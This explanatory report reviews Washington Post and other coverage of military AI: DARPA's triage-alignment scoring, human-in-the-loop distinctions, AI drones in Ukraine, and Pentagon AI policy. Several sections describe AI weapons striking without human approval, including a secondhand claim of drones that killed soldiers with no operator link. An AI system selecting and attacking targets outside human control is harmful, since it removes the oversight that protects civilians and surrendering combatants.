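# Pranshu Verma's Washington Post coverage of military and national-security uses of AI

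## Who is Pranshu Verma, and which stories make up this coverage?

Pranshu Verma covers defense technology for The Washington Post. He has written about military uses of artificial intelligence since 2022, when one of his first stories for the paper covered a Pentagon research agency's plans to use AI in battlefield decisions. By 2026, Ukrainian drones were using AI to steer into their targets, and the US military was using it to suggest targets in a war with Iran. The main policy question behind such reporting is how much of the decision to kill still rests with a person.

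Verma reported on business and technology before covering military and national-security uses of AI. The Post hired him from The Boston Globe, where he covered the city's start-ups. He was to join the Post's technology team on March 14, 2022, according to the editors' memo, which Roush (2022) published on the trade site Talking Biz News in *Washington Posts hires Verma to cover innovations*. Before the Globe, Verma reported on diplomacy and profiled the targets of Trump administration sanctions for the Washington bureau of The New York Times.

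In May 2025 the Post made Verma its New Delhi bureau chief, responsible for India and four neighboring countries, according to NDTV's *Who Is Pranshu Verma, Washington Post New Delhi Bureau Chief*. On February 4, 2026, the paper laid off about 300 people, roughly a third of its newsroom, including Verma. He had been in the job about seven months, according to ThePrint's *Delhi bureau chief among 300 journalists fired by Washington Post* (2026). The same cuts closed the Post's Ukraine bureau, its largest outside Washington, and eliminated much of its staff in the country where the drone war was going on.

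Verma later returned to the Post, and Roush (2026), in *Washington Post taps Verma to cover defense tech*, announced his new beat on August 19, 2026. Roush describes Verma as running the New Delhi bureau "for the past year", which is hard to reconcile with a layoff in February, and neither mentions the layoff nor explains the return. The Nightly, an Australian news site, ran a Post story under Verma's byline on July 30, so he was writing for the Post again almost three weeks before the announcement.

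### The stories and their bylines

Two stories that certainly carry Verma's byline stand at either end of this period:

- March 29, 2022: Verma (2022), in *The military wants AI to replace human decision-making in battle*, wrote about the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military, and its interest in AI for triage, the choice of which injured people to treat first.
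- July 30, 2026: Verma, in *A shrinking weapons stockpile is testing the Pentagon’s sweeping new strategy*, reported that the Pentagon had asked defense start-ups to help refill an arsenal that the Iran war was emptying.

The 2022 entry is based on a library record and summaries of the story. The record confirms the byline and shows that Verma opened with the August 2021 suicide bombing at Kabul's airport, which killed 183 people. The 2026 entry is based on the full text. This list includes only stories with confirmed bylines and may be incomplete, since Verma spent three years on the technology team between 2022 and 2026.

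The July 2026 story is only partly about AI. Verma built it around a late-June meeting where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told more than a dozen technology firms that the Pentagon needed their help to restock quickly. The firms included Shield AI, which makes software for AI-piloted aircraft, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Hegseth asked each executive what kept their company from producing more. Several named slow contracting and start-ups' difficulty raising enough money up front for a large production run.

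The figures come mostly from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It estimated that the US stock of Patriot interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, had fallen by more than 60 percent, from 2,200 before the war to fewer than 827. The stock of THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, had fallen by more than a third, from 452 to fewer than 278. CSIS thought that rebuilding the stocks could take three years or longer.

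Verma contrasted this with the Pentagon's buying plans. It wanted 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles over three years, starting in 2027. It also planned to order at least 500 a year of a hypersonic missile called Blackbeard from the start-up Castelion, and perhaps 12,000 over five years if the missile passed its tests. Castelion's chief executive, Bryon Hargis, put the price at about $500,000 each, compared with around $5 million for similar weapons. At those prices, 12,000 missiles would cost about $6 billion instead of about $60 billion.

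This argument has a gap, though, because the shortages that take longest to fix are in interceptors, which are defensive, while the start-up orders Verma describes are for strike missiles. A cheap cruise missile can replace an expensive one, but it can't shoot down a ballistic missile aimed at a US base. The orders may well relieve the shortage of strike weapons, some of which CSIS expected to take only months to replace anyway, without easing the worse shortage of interceptors.

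The story is well sourced on what happened at the meeting but draws on a narrower range of sources to interpret it. Three people familiar with the meeting described it, some of them anonymously. Hargis and Doug Denneny, who runs the cruise missile start-up CoAspire, spoke on the record. Both stand to gain contracts, but they were frank about the difficulty. Hargis expected "tremendous amounts of pain" in meeting the promises, and Denneny warned that the rush could overwhelm the subcontractors who supply the parts. Jerry McGinn of CSIS, an outside skeptic, cautioned that mass-producing a weapon is different from building one. Verma quoted nobody from the older contractors, whom he described as slower but far more experienced. He also didn't explain what the AI in any of these weapons does or who would approve a strike.

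Other Post reporters have also taken up those questions, and their work is easy to misattribute. *The war in Ukraine is spurring a revolution in drone warfare* (Hudson and Khudov, 2023) covered AI drones in Ukraine in July 2023 and included a warning from the drone expert Paul Scharre that AI drone software costs almost nothing to copy once developed. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) covered Foundation, a start-up building armed humanlike robots. A reprint of that story appeared two days after Verma's new beat was announced, so the beat plainly does not give him the whole subject.

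On March 4, the Post published its best-known 2026 story on military AI, about the US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and identifying targets. The Conversation's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* cites that story for the claim that AI helped the military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites the Post for the claim that the systems suggested hundreds of targets. Neither article credits Verma. He probably wasn't involved, since the story came out a month after the layoff, but the date alone doesn't rule it out.

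### What the person does when the drone finds a vehicle

Reporting on military AI uses a few terms that sound alike but mean different things. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. The news site Worldcrunch describes such weapons as arms that could identify and kill someone "without a human signing off on pulling the trigger". A weapon that flies without a pilot or has AI on board is not autonomous in this sense if a person must still act between switching it on and the attack.

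"AI-enabled drone" is a broader category that covers any drone that uses AI for some tasks, though a person may still choose the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists the tasks that Ukrainian software performs, including perceiving the surroundings, recognizing targets, navigating and making the final approach. The software comes on compact ch"modules", which are chips that sometimes have a camera attached, and manufacturers can fit them to a small drone or to a gun turret on a ground vehicle. A drone may have one of these abilities or all of them, and readers can't tell which from the word "AI" in a headline.

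Suppose a drone is flying over a road and its software picks out a vehicle that looks like a military truck.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, a drone marks a truck on the operator's screen. The operator looks at the picture, decides whether the truck is military and whether anyone else is near it, and then approves or refuses the strike. If the operator does nothing, the drone does not strike.

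With a human on the loop, the drone marks the truck and begins its attack by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. An operator who does nothing, whether distracted, unsure, or in charge of twenty other drones, in effect allows the strike.

When the human is out of the loop, a person chooses the stretch of road, tells the software what sort of vehicle to look for and launches the drone. The drone then finds a truck and attacks it without anyone approving or supervising the strike. The person has still made a decision, but it was about a kind of target in a certain area, and they may never learn which truck the drone attacked.

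By the definition above, the drone is an autonomous weapon whether a human is on the loop or out of it, because in both cases it can strike without anyone acting first. People who promise to keep "a human involved" could mean either of the first two arrangements, which differ greatly.

Radio jamming blurs the lines further because an enemy can use it to change how much control the operator has during a flight. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* raises the question of what happens if an adversary breaks the connection between the person and the weapon. If the operator has to approve the strike and the link fails first, the drone can't attack. If the operator can only veto the strike, losing the link removes the veto, and the drone then operates without human control unless its designers made it break off when it loses contact.

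Much of the AI on drones in Ukraine addresses this problem more modestly, through terminal guidance software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target, often after jamming has cut the radio link. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*, puts that stretch at the final several hundred meters. In the example, the operator chooses the truck, the link drops, and the software keeps the truck in view and flies the drone into it. Because a person selected the target, this is an AI-enabled drone and not an autonomous weapon. But the approval is a few seconds old by the time the drone hits, and if a school bus pulls up beside the truck in the meantime, nobody can call the drone off.

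Today's drones are not far from full autonomy. Semafor argues that getting them to find targets on their own is mainly a software challenge, and civilian companies are working on it too. An update could take the human out of the loop without changing anything an observer on the ground could see. To learn whether a unit's drones still have a human in the loop, a reporter has to ask the people who operate or program them, who have reasons not to answer.

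Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a real check either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, says in the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation", since there is little reason to think that people double-checking an AI will catch every mistake. Khlaaf was talking about generative AI in military decision-making, where the objection is probably stronger than it is for an operator who has a clear picture of one truck and can at least see that it is a truck. An analyst who receives a target from software that has combined many sources of intelligence would have to redo much of that work to know whether the target is right.

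How often the software may be wrong is a separate question from who approves a strike. Semafor contrasts a weapon that has a 99.9999 percent chance of hitting the intended target with one that has a 90 percent chance. Over a million attacks, the first would miss its target once and the second 100,000 times. Someone might reasonably accept the first weapon without human supervision but refuse the second even if an operator approved every strike, if the operator had to rely solely on the software to identify the targeted vehicle.

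All of these definitions assume one weapon and one moment of decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues instead for treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and for rewriting the definition of an autonomous weapon to match. Suppose a satellite spots the truck, one program identifies it, another assigns a drone, and the drone only flies where it is sent. No single part both selects the target and attacks it, so none of them is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, even if no person took part at any point. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 has ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

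## What did Verma report about military and security AI from 2022 to 2024?

Verma's March 2022 story, *The military wants AI to replace human decision-making in battle*, covered DARPA's plans for software that could make triage decisions after attacks like the Kabul airport bombing, where 13 of the dead were US service members. DARPA had published its call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), two weeks earlier. It defined a mass casualty event as one that overwhelms the medical staff, supplies and equipment immediately available. In such an event, some of the injured have to wait, and experienced medics often disagree about who should.

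### Removing human bias or copying it

Outside accounts often said the program's purpose was to remove human bias. In *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Rojahn, Palu and colleagues (2023) described the hope that unbiased software would make better triage decisions and so save lives. Ditz (2022) attributed the same assumption to DARPA in *Military Wants AI Decision-Makers To Replace Humans*, a critical opinion piece published the week after Verma's story. Ditz doubted that the software would put saving lives first, since the military would build it around its highest officials' priorities.

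DARPA made a different case in its call for proposals, arguing that troops have to make many decisions quickly and that software could lighten that load. For example, soldiers with little medical training could use an algorithm modeled on a group of highly experienced medics, and the commander of a combat hospital could have one tuned to their own way of making decisions.

Some of what the algorithm copies might well count as bias. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues list the traits that the program went on to measure, including how far a medic favors patients from their own unit and how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened. Software might be steadier than a frightened medic, but it would also apply any favoritism it copied consistently. The First Geneva Convention allows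 only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an algorithm that faithfully copied a medic's favoritism could break the law.

### How the program scores an algorithm

Developers usually test an AI system against known right answers. That doesn't work when trusted experts disagree, as Matt Turek, then the program's manager, explained in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Turek's team borrowed an idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers check whether a computer's line falls within the range of the experts' lines. DARPA wanted to check whether an AI's decisions fall within the range of experts' decisions in the same way.

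Researchers begin by choosing attributes, the traits that lead capable medics to decide differently. One of DARPA's examples is risk tolerance. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), who worked on the program, describe another in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*: how strongly a medic prioritizes saving the most people. A medic high on this attribute may treat several moderately injured soldiers before one who is badly hurt if that saves more people, while a medic low on it treats the worst injured first, even if fewer survive.

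Researchers measure an attribute by giving medics scenarios that force a choice. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios in this format. Each has background, a question and several possible decisions, which the researchers labeled as high or low on an attribute.

Cohn and colleagues then convert the medic's answers into a distribution that shows how often the medic leans each way, because even someone determined to save the most people will sometimes stop for the worst injured. They also tried giving each medic a single number, but the resulting scores mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions that the team had written to match perfectly.

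The algorithm answers the same questions, and the researchers compare its distribution with the medic's. This produces an alignment score, which in DARPA's outline runs from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment). Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions.

In an invented example, a medic and two algorithms answer the same ten questions. For each question, they choose between saving the most people and treating the worst injured. The score is one minus the divergence.

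| | Save the most people | Treat the worst injured | Same choice as the medic | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 8 | 2 | | |
| Algorithm A | 8 | 2 | 6 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Algorithm B | 0 | 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.39 |

Algorithm B's score depends on how far its split of 0 and 100 percent is from the medic's split of 80 and 20 percent. The two splits average to 40 and 60 percent. The medic's split is 0.48 bits from that average, and B's is 0.74 bits from it. The mean of those distances is 0.61, and subtracting it from 1 gives B a score of 0.39. Algorithm A has the same split as the medic, so its distance is zero and its score is 1.

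But A treats the worst injured in two different cases from the medic's two, so they disagree on four of the ten questions. This simplified score misses that because it compares only the overall split. DARPA, however, asked for an aligned algorithm to show the same attributes as the medic in the same circumstances.

The last step is to find out whether people will delegate decisions to an algorithm with a high score. DARPA proposed showing triage professionals the choices of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm with no knowledge of the attributes, and an experienced human, without telling them which was which. The professionals would then pick the one they would delegate to. In the first phase, DARPA wanted them to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline 60 percent of the time. It gave the second-phase target as 85 percent in one place and 80 percent in another.

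These targets only compare one algorithm with another. An aligned algorithm could reach 85 percent even if every participant would rather have the human. The test also doesn't measure whether more patients would live. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defined trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision, and said the program focused on human traits instead of the error rates engineers normally use. That focus makes sense for choices between two defensible options, but triage also involves plain mistakes, such as failing to notice who is bleeding to death. A medic could willingly delegate to an algorithm that misses the same things they do.

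### Did DARPA want to replace human judgment?

Verma's headline was right about DARPA's goal for triage. DARPA asked for algorithms that could take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", meaning that nobody would approve or supervise individual decisions. It ruled out proposals that needed a person in or on the loop to make difficult choices, in testing or in actual use.

DARPA was also studying when people would delegate, which was a step toward the same goal. If a commander trusts an algorithm enough to let it work unsupervised, it replaces the commander's judgment about each patient, though the commander still makes the earlier decision to delegate.

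The words "in battle" are more misleading, since they could suggest decisions about whom to attack, while both of the program's test cases were medical. The program was also basic research, and DARPA told bidders not to build the battlefield systems it had described as examples. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought the military was much closer to using such software, and for a much wider range of decisions.

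DARPA's later descriptions of the research varied. In *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek expected it to support both fully automated and semi-automated systems, with humans able to override the algorithm. *When should machines decide?* (2024) described the aim as developing algorithms that people trust to decide independently. An override would return a human to a supervisory role, but it would be of little use to a medic treating one patient while the software ranked thirty others.

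Rojahn and colleagues mention another objection, that it is unclear who bears the moral blame when an AI's decision leads to a death. DARPA's answer for the combat hospital was that the senior doctor in charge would probably be held responsible for the software's decisions as well as the staff's. The family would then have someone to hold to account, but it is harder to say what that doctor did wrong if the algorithm scored well and then failed in a situation nobody had tested, another danger that Rojahn and colleagues raise.

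Ditz mainly worried that the Pentagon would go beyond medical care, and that prediction has held up fairly well, since the program had expanded into cybersecurity by 2025. Cohn and colleagues suggest that the same methods could apply to rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force, though they tested the methods only on triage. Copying a trusted commander's tolerance for risk would be far more serious if the decision were whether to fire.

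### What the research found

DARPA announced the research teams in June 2023. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure the human attributes, while Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the algorithms. CACI, a defense contractor, would run the evaluation, and two other groups would advise on policy and ethics. The first phase covered triage by small units far from a hospital. DARPA had planned for the second phase to cover mass casualties, with algorithms tuned to one person instead of a group.

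Turek had expected the algorithms to need methods that didn't rely mainly on training data, because methods that do can fail badly in unfamiliar situations. The teams nonetheless made heavy use of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a system in which a language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute. A simple calculation then picks the option closest to the chosen person's profile. This makes the final choice easier to inspect than if the model made it directly, but the ratings still come from the model. Parallax's researchers instead used a system that retrieves and adapts past triage decisions.

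In their first test, with 32 participants including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, Cohn and colleagues found no significant relationship between alignment and trust for either of two attributes. They thought they had asked too few questions, about 12 per attribute, when their preliminary analysis had suggested 30 to 50. They then redesigned the scenarios, adding a measure of how badly each patient was hurt. This time alignment predicted trust for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for the one about patients' later quality of life.

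The team then rescored the same answers with a new method that compared each person's choices with those of a larger group. Alignment now predicted trust for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but the researchers developed it after the old one had failed on this attribute, and there are usually several reasonable ways to rescore a disappointing result. Repeating the finding with new participants would be much more convincing.

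McVay and colleagues on the evaluation team report results from a larger group of 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. When participants had to choose between an aligned AI and a baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time, matching the higher of DARPA's two second-phase targets. Their answers to the written questions also predicted how they behaved in a virtual reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients. The attributes therefore seem to reflect part of how medics actually work.

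The link between alignment and trust was much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.22. Differences in alignment therefore accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in how much people trusted each AI. The two findings are compatible because someone may consistently prefer the algorithm that decides more as they do and still not trust it very much. McVay and colleagues give no comparable figure for how often participants preferred the AI to a human medic, which is the comparison that matters most if the software is to replace medics.

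Kitware says the second phase began in April 2025 and aims for delegation with no human in the loop, although the company presents its first-phase work as support for human decision-makers. Kitware's own second-phase work is on defending computer networks, where the software has to weigh keeping data secret against keeping systems running.

In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tried the method with British medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton, using DARPA's tools. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers measured the medics' preferences at a desk and then in virtual reality, with questions such as whether to treat an injured attacker or a victim first. The medics then reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't, and said whether they would delegate to that person. They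 learned only afterward that it was an AI. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 but gave no results.

Hiding the AI's identity is a sensible way to test whether people respond to the decisions themselves, but it also removes one of the main reasons people might refuse to delegate. Rojahn and colleagues surveyed 203 Americans in 2021 and found that respondents strongly preferred human professionals to make medical decisions, even though they thought humans were more likely than AI to make culturally biased ones. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which telling people that an AI had outperformed a human doctor barely changed their trust in it. A medic in the field would know that the advice came from software, so the blinded studies probably overstate how willing medics would be to hand over the decision.

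### Gaming and propaganda

Two other Post stories from these years may also be Verma's, though their bylines are less certain. One, from June 2022, covered the US military's use of video gaming culture in recruitment. The topic has little to do with AI except where gaming skills carry over to new weapons, such as drones flown by watching a screen.

The other story, from May 2024, covered six AI-generated news broadcasts that ISIS affiliates had released. The AI produced propaganda and had no part in any decision to use force. The Pentagon can set rules for how much control to give the software it buys, but those rules have no effect on a militant group that uses AI to make videos.

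## What does the reporting say about AI drones in Ukraine?

No known story about AI drones in Ukraine carries Verma's byline, and the record on them comes from other reporters and researchers. Verma's Post colleagues Hudson and Khudov described a trial at a test field in rural Ukraine in 2023. Jamming equipment cut the link between a bomb-carrying drone and its operator, but the drone sped up and destroyed a preselected target instead of crashing. Much of what people now call AI drone warfare in Ukraine is a refinement of this ability to hit a chosen target after losing contact with the operator.

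The most common attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the picture breaks up and the commands stop arriving. Other jammers drown out the satellite signals that a drone uses to find its position. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A drone that can finish the attack by itself does not need the radio link that jammers disrupt.

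### From launch to strike

Software can take over parts of an attack one at a time, beginning with navigation. A drone without satellite signals can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, or by estimating how far it has moved between video frames. The operator's work comes mostly before takeoff. OODA Loop's *The robots are coming* excerpts an account of an operator named Sherstyuk, who marked targets and possible obstacles on a map and pressed start. Two reconnaissance drones then worked out their own routes, and two bombers followed.

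Next, the drone must recognize objects. A program trained on combat footage picks out shapes that look like trucks or tanks and marks them on the operator's screen. CSIS reports that the range of this software grew from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and up to 2 kilometers in good conditions. Developers train small programs on small datasets because the chips on a cheap drone can't run larger ones. Small programs are also quick to retrain when the enemy changes its camouflage. CSIS says the software can identify decoys that fool people, but it also lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among the things AI has trouble tracking.

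The operator looks at the marked object and decides whether to attack it. That may be hard to do well at 2 kilometers, where a truck could be little more than a smudge on a cheap camera.

Locking on is a separate step and can work without recognition. The operator selects a patch of the picture, and the software looks for the same patch in each new frame. It doesn't need to identify the patch as a truck, so the operator alone decides what to attack. If the software both recognizes trucks and locks onto them without the operator's approval, the drone can choose its own target, which can make it an autonomous weapon.

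Once the drone locks onto a target, terminal guidance steers it to keep the target in the middle of the picture until it hits. An operator who has lost the link by then cannot intervene.

Ukraine said it relied on this arrangement when it attacked Russian air bases in June 2025. The drones switched to AI after losing their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that they destroyed at least 13 planes, worth $7 billion by Ukraine's estimate. Parked bombers are among the easiest targets for such software because they are large, stationary and hard to confuse with anything civilian. Success against them is little evidence of how well the same methods would distinguish soldiers from farmers.

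Even systems that look alike can differ in when a person approves an attack. Sherstyuk's bombers found their targets and waited for his approval. He then talked to his son on the phone while they carried out the attack, and a fifth drone went to check the damage. By contrast, *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes small swarms that coordinate among themselves under one pilot, with people deciding on lethal force in advance. A Ukrainian officer said, "You set the target and they do the rest." If the officer meant a particular bunker, this is not very different from firing artillery at it, but if "the target" can be any vehicle along a road, the swarm makes the most important choice, which is which vehicle to attack.

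### How much difference the software makes

Published estimates of the software's benefit are large but vary. CSIS says autonomous navigation raised the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The official cited by GZERO Media put the earlier rate at 30–50 percent and predicted 80 percent for the new drones.

The number of drones saved depends heavily on the hit rate without the software. At a 10 percent hit rate, a unit needs ten drones on average for each hit. At 50 percent it needs two, and at 80 percent it needs 1.25. Software that raises the rate to 80 percent could therefore save nearly nine drones per hit if the rate was 10 percent before, but less than one if it was 50 percent. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers, many of whom have reason to prefer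 the more flattering numbers. It also cautions that precision is not very high, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone to come within a "reasonable radius" rather than strike an exact point.

The software also lets less experienced soldiers fly drones. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas training once took many hours of flying. For an army with far fewer people than its enemy, the shorter training may matter as much as the higher hit rate.

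AI drones were a small part of the war for longer than headlines suggested. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, found that neither side was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. In January 2026, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarized New York Times reporting that both armies were using drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own. But pilots still flew most drones that spring, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*.

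### What companies and Ukraine get from testing

Arms makers want to test in Ukraine partly because they have few realistic places to test at home. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms couldn't get access to a site to refine their products under battlefield conditions. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, wanted to provide such a site. It ruled out Ukraine because of political sensitivities and regulatory hurdles, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government platform. Some well-funded US companies have tested there anyway, but most smaller ones lack the money or government backing.

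Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, is one of the best-connected foreign firms. The Insider's *General AI* calls it a key player in the Ukrainian military's adoption of AI. Schmidt argues that the war has produced one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. He may be right, but he also runs a company that depends on other governments believing this.

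Ukraine has tried to make testing easier for firms that can't send a team. In July 2025 Brave1, the government's defense technology agency, launched "Test in Ukraine". A foreign company ships its weapon to Ukraine and trains the users online, and Ukrainian forces test it and report back. The company learns whether its product survives real jamming and Ukraine gets early access to equipment it might want to buy, but the soldiers bear the risk if a prototype fails during a mission.

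Ukraine can also offer combat footage. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the country agreed to let up to 12 British defense companies train AI on its battlefield data through the Avengers Labs platform. The companies have to work inside Ukraine's protected system, and the data can't leave it. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would be only about 46 hours of continuous video, so the collection's value depends heavily on how varied the frames are and whether someone has labeled what they show.

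Keeping the footage in Ukraine protects the footage, including anything that reveals Ukrainian positions or tactics, but it does less to protect what a program has learned from it. If a British company can take its trained software home, it takes much of the benefit too, so the terms on removing trained software matter more than where the footage is stored.

Russia can also get the software by recovering a drone that failed to explode. CSIS says that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the onboard software much slower to reproduce. This partly answers Paul Scharre's warning, in Hudson and Khudov's story, that such software costs almost nothing to copy. Encryption may delay an enemy who has only a captured drone, but someone who already has the code can still pass it on.

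Ukrainian officials describe the exchange as necessary. Tsvok, who heads the Defense Ministry's new AI center, told AP in April 2026 that AI was "about our survival". Tsvok also predicted a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, in which the side that has more data and understands it better would have the advantage. If Tsvok is right, Ukraine is giving partners access to one of its most valuable military assets.

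Ukraine has been doing so without much of a long-term plan. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that the government had concentrated on immediate tactical solutions, and attributed this to limited management capacity and political leaders' inexperience with war. That focus is understandable in a country under attack, but it makes Ukraine more likely to settle questions about control of the technology case by case.

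### Has a drone already killed without human approval?

CSIS concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. Its study covers events up to December 2024, when Ukrainian forces carried out their first fully unmanned attack, near the village of Lyptsi. They used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the robots remotely, so the attack wasn't autonomous.

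New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 10, 2026) reported a claim that seems to contradict CSIS. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer and defense industry figure, said that a Ukrainian military unit had tested ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier, in what the developers called "Terminator mode".

According to Glavnoe.in.ua, Kokhanovskyy said the drones flew three to five kilometers to a set section of the front, then searched for targets and attacked them. They had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Afterward the unit sent in human-piloted drones to check the results. Kokhanovskyy said the AI drones had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

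He was not there himself and was passing on what the unit had found. Later retellings have made his account sound more certain than it was. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) changed "a couple of soldiers" to two soldiers killed and described the manufacturer as having "confirmed" the deaths.

The follow-up flights are also weaker evidence than they seem. They could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but without video from the attacking drones, they couldn't easily show that those drones had caused the damage, because artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that stretch of front. They also couldn't show how the software had classified its targets.

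The claim is still worth taking seriously because none of the steps would have required a technical breakthrough, especially if the software only had to attack whatever it found. Kokhanovskyy also said that the developers never used the system more widely, which would be an odd thing to add if he was trying to sell it. But Tom's Hardware reported that he spoke at a press conference where officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defense companies. A developer might well want to show there that the technology already works. The test probably happened in some form, but the only evidence for the deaths is one secondhand account.

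If the account is accurate, CSIS could still be right by its own definition of autonomy, which is pursuing a goal with little supervision in complex and unpredictable conditions. A drone that attacks everything in a given area doesn't need that much ability, but it would be an autonomous weapon. Even very crude software is enough to make one, and crude software is also the most dangerous to people who shouldn't be targets.

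Such software could miss a surrender. In June 2025, Russian soldiers surrendered to a wheeled drone carrying 138 pounds of explosives by holding up cardboard signs, which other drones filmed from above, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, which cites the Post. Someone watching that video could see that the men were surrendering, but nobody was watching video from the ten quadcopters, and instructions to destroy whatever the software found would have made no exception for these men.

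Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) suggests that the test would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat, but this overlooks a 2021 report by a United Nations panel. The panel described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that could attack without a data link, though it didn't say outright that they had killed anyone.

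Kyiv has not confirmed the test. It officially says it fields no systems that can select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. Accounts of its domestic rule differ. Small Wars Journal says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which, taken literally, would outlaw the terminal guidance Ukraine openly uses. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which fits the evidence better. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so the ban's exact scope may be hard to determine.

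The rule may change if the talks with defense companies succeed. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year.

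## How is the Pentagon adopting AI, and who decides when a weapon kills?

The July 2026 story on the weapons stockpile is the only known Verma story that covers the Pentagon's adoption of AI or its policy on autonomous weapons, so what follows comes from other sources. Tara Copp, Elizabeth Dwoskin and Ian Duncan, not Verma, wrote the Post's March 4 story about Claude and the Maven Smart System, according to a footnote in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

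### An "AI first" force

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed ahead of almost everything else. It called for an "AI first" fighting force and set new deadlines for AI development, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The strategy also broadened the meaning of "responsible AI," which had been the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy. The term now includes using models free from "usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. A usage policy lists what a company's customers may not do with its AI. A developer that refused to let its model fire weapons would therefore fall short of the Pentagon's standard of responsibility.

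Much of the Pentagon's AI use has little to do with weapons. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said AI had greatly cut the time it takes to write the reports that Congress requires, according to Fortune (2026). There were about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. People ought to check what the AI writes in them, because these reports are one of the main ways Congress supervises the Pentagon.

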